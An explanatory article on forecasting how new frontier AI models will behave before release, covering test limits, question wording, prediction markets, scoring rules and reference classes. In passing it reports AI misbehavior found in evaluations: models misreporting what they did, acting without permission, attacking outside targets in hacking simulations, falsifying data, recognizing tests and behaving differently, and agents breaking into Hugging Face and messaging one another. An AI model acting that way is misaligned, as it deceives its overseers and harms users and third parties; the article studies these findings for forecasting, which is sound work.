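# Forecasting the behavior of frontier AI systems that have no track record

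## What is being forecast, and why a new model has no record

Forecasting the behavior of a new AI model means estimating, before its public release, what it will be able to do, how often it will misbehave and how bad its worst failures could be. The problem arises mostly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because developers release new ones every few months and large numbers of people start using them almost at once. A candidate model is one being assessed before release. Its predecessor is the earlier model, usually from the same developer, that it would replace. Since nobody has yet used the candidate at scale, forecasters rely on tests, the history of earlier models, and lessons from how investors price companies on their first day of trading and how bookmakers set odds on players who have never competed at that level.

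OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. It planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. But it was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools where that might be unsafe. On September 28 OpenAI held the model back, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Reports differed on whether the release was cancelled, as Zeff wrote, or delayed, as Beaumont (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

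Before deciding, someone in Jain's position would want to know how many tasks the candidate can finish that the predecessor could not. They would also want to know in how many of every 100,000 tasks the candidate will do something its user never authorized, and how that rate compares with the predecessor's. They would need estimates, too, of how much damage will follow when the candidate goes wrong and how much of that damage the safeguards will stop.

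OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document issued with the model, gives a partial answer for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its own employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%). At those rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags with GPT-6 Astra and about 1,350 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI advises against reading the figures as a direct measure of safety among outside customers, whose work differs from that of its staff. The figures also don't measure how much harm each flagged action would cause.

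### Capability, propensity and consequences

Capability is what a model can do when somebody sets it up and prompts it well. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI also rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. The rating means that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. It does not measure whether the model would do so unasked.

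These forecasts concern a model's propensity, which is how often it does something in a given range of situations. The rate depends as much on the situations as on the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Because a change in wording cut the rate about thirtyfold, a propensity forecast is close to meaningless unless it specifies the situations it covers.

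Capability and propensity can also change independently. On most of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was more capable and better behaved than its predecessor, while GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable but worse behaved in the two respects that mattered.

Consequences in the world depend on both, and also on who uses the model and what stands in their way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two products are one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that an earlier pair built the same way would be similarly aligned because they shared an underlying model. But a malicious biologist or hacker could plainly do more harm with the version that had weaker safeguards.

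Improvements in safeguards and capability can also have opposite effects on harm. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hostile cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also better at hacking, so each request it doesn't refuse could do more harm. The refusal rates alone therefore don't show whether total harm would rise or fall.

Forecasters seem to find the consequences of AI harder to predict than its capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important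 problem, about three times the actual share. Epoch AI suspects that the forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on the real-world questions.

### Why a test result is not a track record

A track record consists of the observed outcomes of a specific system in real use. A new system has none on release day, no matter how much it has been tested, because tests differ from real use in their users, tools and scale.

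OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, so these tests make a model look worse than it will be in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Testing can also make a model look better than it will be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that test suites may miss the situations in which a new model misbehaves, and that models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently.

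Models now recognize evaluations often enough to spoil some results. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo had three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

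Testing also differs from deployment in the tools a model uses. A deployed model works with live files, accounts and services, which testers have to imitate. In OpenAI's rerun of employees' tasks, another language model simulated the tools. A judge model shown pairs of task records, one real and one simulated, mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Even a close imitation can mislead. In an earlier OpenAI study, one behavior was 21 times as common after release as predicted by deployment simulation, which reruns real past conversations with the new model.

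A model also handles far more tasks in real use than in testing. Suppose it does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A test of 54,218 tasks would have about a 5% chance of turning up at least one case, while a billion tasks in real use would produce about a thousand.

Outside testers may also be given a model that differs slightly from the one released. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. During testing, it found that an early variant, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, so the first result, though correct and useful, described a model that the public never got.

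### Three degrees of novelty

How far a predecessor's record can stand in for the missing one depends on how new the candidate is.

A small successor is a modest revision that people will use for much the same things. When GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, for example, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach as "largely the same" as before. The predecessor's observed rates are the natural starting point for forecasting such a model, but even a small successor can behave quite differently. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the other nine changed by less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.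 GPT-6.1 Astra, a small successor by its version number, regressed so much that OpenAI did not launch it.

A model belongs to a new generation if it can do things that its predecessor could not. GPT-6 Astra qualifies because of its jump in cybersecurity, regardless of the "new generation" slogan in its launch post. The predecessor's record still helps forecast ordinary behavior, but not failures that require the new abilities, because the older model could not have failed in those ways.

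Developers can give a model new powers to act without changing the model, by giving it new tools, letting it work alone for long stretches, or running it as many agents at once. In July 2025 OpenAI combined a research tool, a remote web browser, a terminal for running code and links to services such as Google Drive in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* lists safeguards added for the risks that came with terminal access and a wider set of users. On September 29, 2026 the company put GPT-6 Astra, then less than four weeks old, inside always-on agents that it calls dots. Any record the model had by then came mostly from people observing its answers.

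Large numbers of agents behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't show. OpenAI began measuring how its agents contact one another after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI had noticed messages between agents working for the same user in Codex during internal testing, but it acknowledges that its measurements still miss them.

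A single release can combine these degrees. The safer course then is to treat it as the most novel of the kinds that apply.

### Probabilities, prices and calibration

Nobody can check a forecast that a serious incident is "unlikely," because readers attach different numbers to the word. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for an event that will clearly either happen or not. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.2, or 20%, that a developer withdraws a model within 90 days of release. A misbehavior rate, by contrast, is a quantity in the world that a forecaster can hold probabilities about, such as a 70% probability that the rate after release will be below 0.1% of tasks.

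Market prices imply probabilities. Suppose a contract trades at 20 cents and pays $1 if the developer withdraws the model and nothing otherwise. A buyer gains 80 cents or loses 20, and breaks even on average if the chance of withdrawal is 20%. Traders who think the chance is higher will buy, which pushes the price up.

Betting odds also imply probabilities. Decimal odds of 5, which return five dollars for each dollar staked, imply a probability of 1/5, or 20%. Bookmakers build in a margin, so the implied probabilities of all outcomes add up to more than 100%. If two evenly matched players each have odds of 1.90, the implied probability for each is 52.6%, and dividing by the sum of the two gives 50%. Fees, thin trading and buyers who want protection more than profit also push prices away from traders' actual probability estimates. A share price is even less direct as a guide to probability,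 since it averages over many possible futures of a company.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About one in five of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance will happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and a calibrated forecaster may still not be useful. If developers withdrew one model in ten, a forecaster who gave every model a 10% chance of being withdrawn would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell a bad model from a good one.

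Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each probability p and its outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 10% to one that does not, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.01, and the score is their average, 0.025. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

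The log score uses only q, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln q

With the minus sign, a lower log score is better, as with the Brier score. Suppose one forecaster gives a severe failure a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the failure occurs. Their log scores are 2.3 and 6.9, and their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.998. The Brier scores are close even though the second forecaster thought the failure a hundred times less likely, so the log score is more informative for rare disasters. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong.

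Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability b and states p expects a Brier score of b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − b), so the expected score is the best, meaning lowest, when p equals b.

In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26 and a log score of 0.72, both slightly worse than the 0.25 and 0.69 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are far too few to show that the panel lacked skill.

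### Who makes these forecasts, and what errors cost them

Developers know the most about the candidate model and have the most at stake. If they underestimate the trouble it will cause, they have to deal with the consequences later. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face incident, and that the company now accepts a 20% computing overhead for safety monitoring. If developers overestimate the trouble, they shelve a sound product while competitors sell theirs, or ship one that refuses harmless requests.

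Outside evaluators such as SecureBio, Apollo Research and UK AISI lose public credibility when they miss a danger. They could also lose credibility with developers if they repeatedly raise false alarms, and they largely depend on developers' cooperation for early access.

Members of forecasting panels risk little beyond their reputations, so they can be candid but also careless. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked round numbers for the question on public concern. Traders risk their own money, and the price of a contract determines how much they can lose. On a 20-cent contract that pays $1, a mistaken buyer loses 20 cents and a mistaken seller loses 80.

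An insurer that covers damage done by a company's AI agents bases its premium on a forecast of how likely that damage is. A 2% yearly chance of a $10 million loss costs the insurer $200,000 a year on average, before expenses and profit. If the true chance is 4%, the insurer loses money on these policies on average, and many claims can come at once because customers may run the same model. If the true chance is 1%, a competitor with a better forecast can offer the same cover for half the price.

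## Writing a question that a new model can settle

A checkable forecast needs resolution criteria as well as a probability. The criteria, written before anyone knows the answer, specify what observation settles the question and who decides. Without them, two people can agree on a 70% chance that the next model will be "better at coding" and still disagree, after using it, about whether it is.

The resolution criteria for a question about an AI model have to describe the test in detail, because the same model can get very different scores under different conditions. A usable question specifies the model version, the effort setting (how much reasoning the model does before it answers), the tools, the number of attempts, the grader, the date and the source of the result. It also specifies how the question will be resolved if somebody changes the test or nobody runs it.

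### Fixing the test

The model version can be hard to specify because the model may not exist yet. Polymarket, an exchange for contracts on future events, ran a market on when OpenAI would release GPT-5. Under its rules, a product counted if it was named GPT-5 or if people recognized it as the successor to GPT-4, but labels like GPT-4.5 were excluded. An open beta or open waitlist counted as a release, but a closed beta did not.

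One name can also refer to more than one system. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls. It returned on July 1 with new safety classifiers, which misjudge some routine coding requests. A coding score from June and one from August could therefore come from different systems.

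A market's payout can depend on the model's effort setting. Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?* listed the high-effort and maximum-effort versions of Claude Opus 5 as separate outcomes, priced at 10% and 62%. A trader could correctly predict that Claude Opus 5 would come first and still lose by picking the wrong setting.

The number of attempts matters even more. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, it will succeed at least once in five independent tries 67% of the time. AI Digest's survey of 2025 forecasts, which Epoch AI analyzed, included a question about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The survey's organizers did not count a score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 because it was the best of five attempts (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). They reasoned that working programmers don't usually get to see the hidden tests that pick out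 the best attempt.

The same survey allowed repeated attempts on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, explains that this was because the human experts on RE-Bench could also see their scores as they worked. Either rule is defensible, but a question needs to state how many attempts are allowed, because scores under the two rules can differ by tens of percentage points.

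A question should also limit the tools a model may use and the money spent running it. In AI Digest's 2026 survey, forecasters predicted how fast the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR would double. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Under the rules in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the model may use tools, but not the internet if the human participants had no access to it. The computing power for a task may cost no more than paying a person to do it equally well.

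Changing the grader partway through can make progress look larger or smaller than it was. FrontierMath forecasters started from OpenAI's own score for o3, about 25%, but the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI notes that its own results are often lower, and its best figure for o3 was 18.7%. The year's gain was about 16 points measured from OpenAI's starting score, but 22 points measured from Epoch AI's.

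Finally, somebody has to apply the rules. Steptoe, a law firm, describes how prediction platforms reached different settlements on contracts about Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance. One trader filed a complaint against the exchange Kalshi, seeking about $3,700. The AI Digest surveys name their judge, Eli Lifland. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland gives being in charge of resolution and scoring as the reason for staying anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard. Anonymity avoids public embarrassment over a ranking, but a judge with no forecast in the contest would be better.

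### How the 2025 survey's questions went wrong

The AI Digest survey was more careful than most, so its problems are instructive.

Four of its questions concerned the risk ratings OpenAI assigned under its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework and dropped persuasion as a category, so nobody could resolve the persuasion question. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions could still be resolved, but only because two OpenAI systems had already reached the required levels. In May Binksmith and colleagues expected to call the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks ambiguous too, because the new framework tracked those risks differently. However, Epoch AI counted it as a Yes in a later analysis.

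That ruling determines whether the panel did better than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Leaving the question out improves the panel's score from 0.26 to 0.14. The organizers would not have had to make the choice if the original question had said what to do in case OpenAI revised its framework.

Several questions gave respondents outdated starting points. The survey put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, still far short of the actual $30.4 billion, so the old baseline explains only part of the miss. xAI then bought the social network X, and the organizers had to plan to estimate how much of xAI's revenue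 came from AI.

On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the survey listed 35% as the best score. The US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but the organizers didn't know that. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents based their forecasts on the 71.7% score that the organizers refused to count, and others on an older 55%.

Some tests changed while the forecasts were open. A July 2025 update altered most of the tasks in OSWorld, which measures how well a model operates a computer, so a forecast made in January was partly about a version of the test that didn't exist yet. About a tenth of OSWorld's tasks also depend on live web pages. For Cybench, the organizers had limited the question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper, regardless of later changes to the benchmark.

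The RE-Bench question had a different fault. It was about "the original 7" tasks, but the score that settled it, 1.13 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five. The scale runs from 0 for the starting code to 1 for an expert's reference solution, and each task has its own estimated maximum, from 1.25 to 2.53. These maximums average 1.82 over all seven tasks, but the average over five could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing, so a five-task score is a poor substitute for a seven-task score.

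Some respondents forecast values above the upper limit of 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects they never considered it. The survey materials may have contributed to the error, because they put the maximum at about 1.5 to 1.8 for a week of human work but around 2.0 with no time limit. A form that stated one maximum and rejected anything above it would have caught the error.

The 2026 questions handle change better. Under Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, if Epoch AI revises its index, the judge will use the latest official scores, adjust them to stay comparable, or declare the question ambiguous. The judge therefore still has much discretion. The time-horizon question accepts a successor test suite of similar difficulty, but it can resolve even if METR stops measuring new models. One Manifold user calculated that with no measurements after Claude Opus 4.6,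 the answer would be 3.7 months, based entirely on models already released.

### Rules of the leaderboard markets

Traders have bet millions of dollars on which company has the best AI model. "Best" usually means first place on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into scores, which visitors can view with or without an adjustment called style control.

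Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. Each model m gets a strength β, chosen to fit the votes as closely as possible. With style control, the probability that people prefer model A's answer to model B's is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

where z measures the difference in style between the two answers and γ measures how much voters care about it. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The method also covers headers, bold text and lists. Without style control, the γz term disappears and a model gets full credit for votes that it won by writing at length.

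Style control changes Arena's rankings. When Arena introduced it in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Polymarket has run two end-of-June markets on the top company, one with style control on and one with it off, and they could have different favorites even if both were priced correctly.

Ties can also cause problems, and markets resolve them in different ways. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, a 2025 listing with $7.5 million in trading volume, broke ties for the top score alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* compares unrounded scores first and uses alphabetical order only as a last resort, so an alphabetical win is very unlikely. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract goes by score, then number of votes, then earlier release. Robinhood's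 *Best AI at the end of 2025* resolved every outcome to No if there was a tie on rank, while Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* counted a tied score as Yes.

Arena has also changed its definition of rank. Its rank column now follows the raw scores and contains no ties, while a separate "rank spread" shows the best and worst positions a model could hold given the statistical uncertainty. Such a change can alter the meaning of a contract that refers to "rank", even if the contract's wording stays the same.

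How a question treats unlisted competitors also matters. In Kalshi's market on the best coding model of 2026, all nine contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. 商傳媒 reports that a panel of eight experts put the chance of that at 9.5%, and that one unlisted company, Abacus.AI, already had the fifth-best model. If the panel is right, the nine companies' true probabilities add up to 90.5%. A forecaster who scales the prices to add up to 100%, as one would with a bookmaker's odds, would make every company look about a tenth more likely to win than it is.

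Prediction markets have different rules for what happens if a leaderboard shuts down. If Arena closed permanently, Polymarket's end-of-2026 market would use another source, while its September 7 market would have resolved to "Other." Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* would resolve to No, however good the models were.

### Selective reporting

Most questions about test scores are about published scores, so forecasters also have to predict what developers will publish. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of scoring at least 90 on some test, and the developer would publish such a score 70% of the time. If nobody else runs the test, the chance that such a score is published is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

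Forecasters can overdo this correction. Many respondents to the 2025 survey thought developers would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because strong hacking skills invite scrutiny. Epoch AI gives this as one of two main reasons the median forecast was 62% when the best score was 82%.

Scores can also be missing because nobody ran the test. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had evaluated them.

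Selective reporting can also raise published scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates undisclosed private testing and selective score reporting on Arena. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes the researchers as saying they learned that a few companies were privately testing several variants of their models. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. A developer who publishes only that score is reporting a real measurement, but it overstates how good the model is.

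It helps to ask separately whether a result will appear by a certain date and what it will be if it does. The second question still covers only results that developers chose to release, so the answer may make the model look better than it is. An outside evaluator who promises in advance to publish every result removes most of this problem.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a manager wants to know whether OpenAI's next flagship model will be "more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra."

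Danger could mean capability, propensity or consequences, and each needs its own question. If the manager worries that the model will attack computers nobody told it to attack, the question is about propensity: will the model do this less often than GPT-6 Astra?

The question must also specify a situation, and UK AISI's hacking challenges provide one. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions in 12% of 499 runs. The forecaster can ask whether the new model's rate will be below 6%. Half the old rate is a sensible threshold because a model with the same 12% propensity is unlikely to fall below it by chance. If runs are independent, such a model would usually take malicious actions in about 46 to 74 of 500 runs, well above the 30 runs that make up 6%.

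The question should also specify the test settings. The test should use the version that OpenAI releases, not an early variant, at the highest effort setting available to the public and with the same tools that GPT-6 Astra had. Every run counts once, and the grader and the definition of a malicious action stay the same. The question also needs a minimum number of runs. A minimum of 400 is safer than 500, which would have disqualified the original test because it had 499 runs.

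Then the forecaster plans for trouble. If UK AISI changes the challenges, it would have to rerun GPT-6 Astra on the new ones for the comparison to hold. If it publishes nothing, the question is void, and a companion question covers that possibility. The finished version reads:

> This question concerns the first model that OpenAI releases to the general public in 2027 and describes as its most capable. Will the released version take malicious actions against outside targets in fewer than 6% of runs of UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges, with instructions that do not mention the internet? The test must include at least 400 runs, each counted once, at the highest publicly available effort setting, with the tools, grader and definitions used for GPT-6 Astra. The answer comes from the first result that UK AISI or OpenAI publishes within 60 days of release. If the challenges, tools, grader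 or definitions change, the threshold becomes half of GPT-6 Astra's rate under the new conditions, and the question is void unless UK AISI publishes that rate by the same deadline. The question is also void if no qualifying result appears. A named judge who has made no forecast on the question settles any dispute. A companion question is whether UK AISI or OpenAI will publish a qualifying result within those 60 days.

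## Choosing a reference class and turning it into a starting estimate

Once a question is well written, the forecaster needs a starting estimate. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI's next flagship model will attack outside targets in fewer than 6% of UK AISI's hacking runs, which is half of GPT-6 Astra's rate. The inside view starts with details of the model itself, such as how OpenAI trained it, which safeguards it added and how early tests went. The outside view starts with similar cases, so here the forecaster would find out how often new models have halved a misbehavior rate. The similar cases are the reference class, and the frequency of the outcome among them is the base rate.

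### Inside and outside views

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular from distributional information. A publisher considering a new novel has singular information about its author, style and plot, and distributional information about the sales of novels in general. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and that this is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

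Builders finish on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak storms. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40%, but a planner who considers them one by one may dismiss them all. The record of similar buildings already includes the effects of every mishap, even those nobody would have thought to list. A safety team that reviews a candidate model's known failure modes one at a time could make the same mistake as the planner.

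Kahneman and Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that the inside view leads to overly optimistic forecasts because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. They also argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique. According to Kahneman and Tversky, detailed knowledge of a case and intense involvement in it make its reference class seem less relevant. If so, the developer's staff, who know the most about a candidate model, are also the most likely to neglect the record of earlier models.

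In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes how a colleague compared their team's project with those of similar teams. The comparison gave a grim forecast that proved extremely accurate. Kahneman calls that accuracy "surely a fluke" and argues only that a properly chosen reference class indicates roughly where the answer lies and may show that the inside view is far off.

Broader evidence comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model grade the reasoning behind 55,463 of the tournament's forecasts. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the explanations, but statistical reasoning, which includes the use of base rates, appeared in only 19%. Inside-view reasoning was among the strongest signs of a weak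 forecaster. Scores from an older text-analysis tool, built to detect comparison classes, had a correlation of 0.28 with forecasters' accuracy over a season, but at most 0.03 with accuracy on single forecasts, because luck has so much influence on any one outcome. These are only correlations, and good forecasters may simply be more likely to think of base rates.

### From a class to an estimate

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure with five steps. The forecaster picks a class with known outcomes, finds its average and spread, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. Then the forecaster judges how well such intuitions predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). The last step moves the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

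Estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books in its category sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. Pulling an estimate toward the class average is called shrinkage.

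Kahneman and Tversky also correct the range around the estimate, because people's own ranges are far too narrow. In the studies they cite, the truth typically fell outside a 98% range more than 25% of the time. Under standard assumptions, the range for one case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.6 makes the range 80% as wide, and a correlation of 0.4 makes it 92% as wide, so even a fairly good impression of the case narrows the range very little. Kahneman and Tversky offered the whole procedure as a suggestion and acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

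Sometimes no reference class seems to fit because the past cases differ too much from one another. Kahneman and Tversky recommend changing the quantity being predicted. For instance, development costs are hard to compare across technologies, but percentages over budget are easier. For AI models, forecasters can use the ratio of the new model's misbehavior rate to its predecessor's. Models delete files without permission and flatter users at very different rates, but forecasters can still compare whether each rate doubled or halved.

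Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, which provide a small reference class of such ratios. The rates for 55% of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If falls are as common as rises, a given rate has about a 27% chance of falling that much and a lower chance of halving. A reasonable first estimate for the question about hacking runs would be 15% to 25%. This estimate is rough because all 20 ratios come from a single pair of models.

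### The classes a new model belongs to

The logician John Venn pointed out in 1876 that every individual thing belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty and people with consumption have different survival rates. No formula determines which class to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

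Kahneman and Tversky describe choosing a reference class as a trade-off. For a new book, the class of all hardcover novels is large but mixed. Books by the same author are much more similar, but there may be few of them, and the new one could sell more or less than any of the others. They suggest that books on the same topic may be the best compromise. A candidate AI model has at least five plausible reference classes, and choosing among them involves a similar trade-off.

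The closest match to a new model is its predecessor, whose record may cover millions of conversations. The simplest way to use that record is the previous-rate baseline, the forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. But a reference class of one model provides only a central estimate, with no indication of how far other models' rates might differ from it.

Models from the same developer form a small reference class. They share the developer's training methods, testing and willingness to delay a launch. From December 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI produced at least six models that would belong in this class: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It held back one of them. A forecaster who counted only released models would have five cases and might conclude that OpenAI never holds a model back. The right class for a forecast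 made before release is therefore all candidate models, including unreleased ones, though outsiders can't count those that a developer shelved without announcing them. The class becomes less useful when a developer changes its methods or rules, and it doesn't exist for a new developer.

A larger class includes frontier releases from every developer. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper on how share prices move around AI launches, lists 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, plus 36 from other providers. These are enough to estimate a base rate, but only roughly. If three of the 29 had led to some kind of incident, the observed rate would be 10%, and the data would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The list also mixes different degrees of novelty. One entry, from October 2024, is an upgraded Claude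 3.5 Sonnet released with a public trial of computer use, so it combined a modest revision with a new ability to act. And because developers copy one another's methods, the 29 releases provide less information than 29 independent cases would.

Forecasters can instead group models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. This makes most sense for forecasting capability, since more compute has generally produced more capable models. There is little reason to expect models trained with similar compute to misbehave at similar rates. Developers often keep compute figures secret, so the class may include only a handful of models whose compute has been estimated. If the candidate used more compute than any earlier model, the class is empty. The class also goes out of date, because better data and methods let developers get more capability from the same compute.

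The broadest class is first releases of any powerful technology, such as the first jet airliners or nuclear power plants. Its main advantage is that some cases are old enough for their worst accidents to be on record. Forecasters can also use it to correct for errors that recur across industries, such as underestimating the cost of first-of-a-kind projects. But the number of cases depends on what counts as powerful and as a first release, so forecasters could draw up different lists. The comparison with AI is also limited because a developer can alter or withdraw a model within days, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades.

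The best mix of reference classes depends on how much the candidate differs from its predecessor. For a minor update, the forecaster should start with the predecessor's rates and base the spread around them on how much rates changed between the developer's past models. For a new generation, the predecessor's record won't include failures that require the new abilities. To estimate those, the forecaster should use earlier generational jumps from all developers, because one developer will have made only a few. Models trained with similar compute can help forecast the candidate's capabilities.

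When a system gains new powers to act, the reference class should be earlier launches that added such powers, regardless of the underlying model. For this purpose, the trial of computer use in October 2024, ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and OpenAI's always-on dots in September 2026 resemble each other more than any of them resembles an ordinary model upgrade. Three cases are too few for a base rate, so the forecaster also has to draw on the broad technology class, especially for severe accidents.

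### Forecasting from a few analogies

With so few cases, a forecaster is reasoning by analogy. It helps to check whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. If it does, the forecaster should be wary of calling the estimate a base rate.

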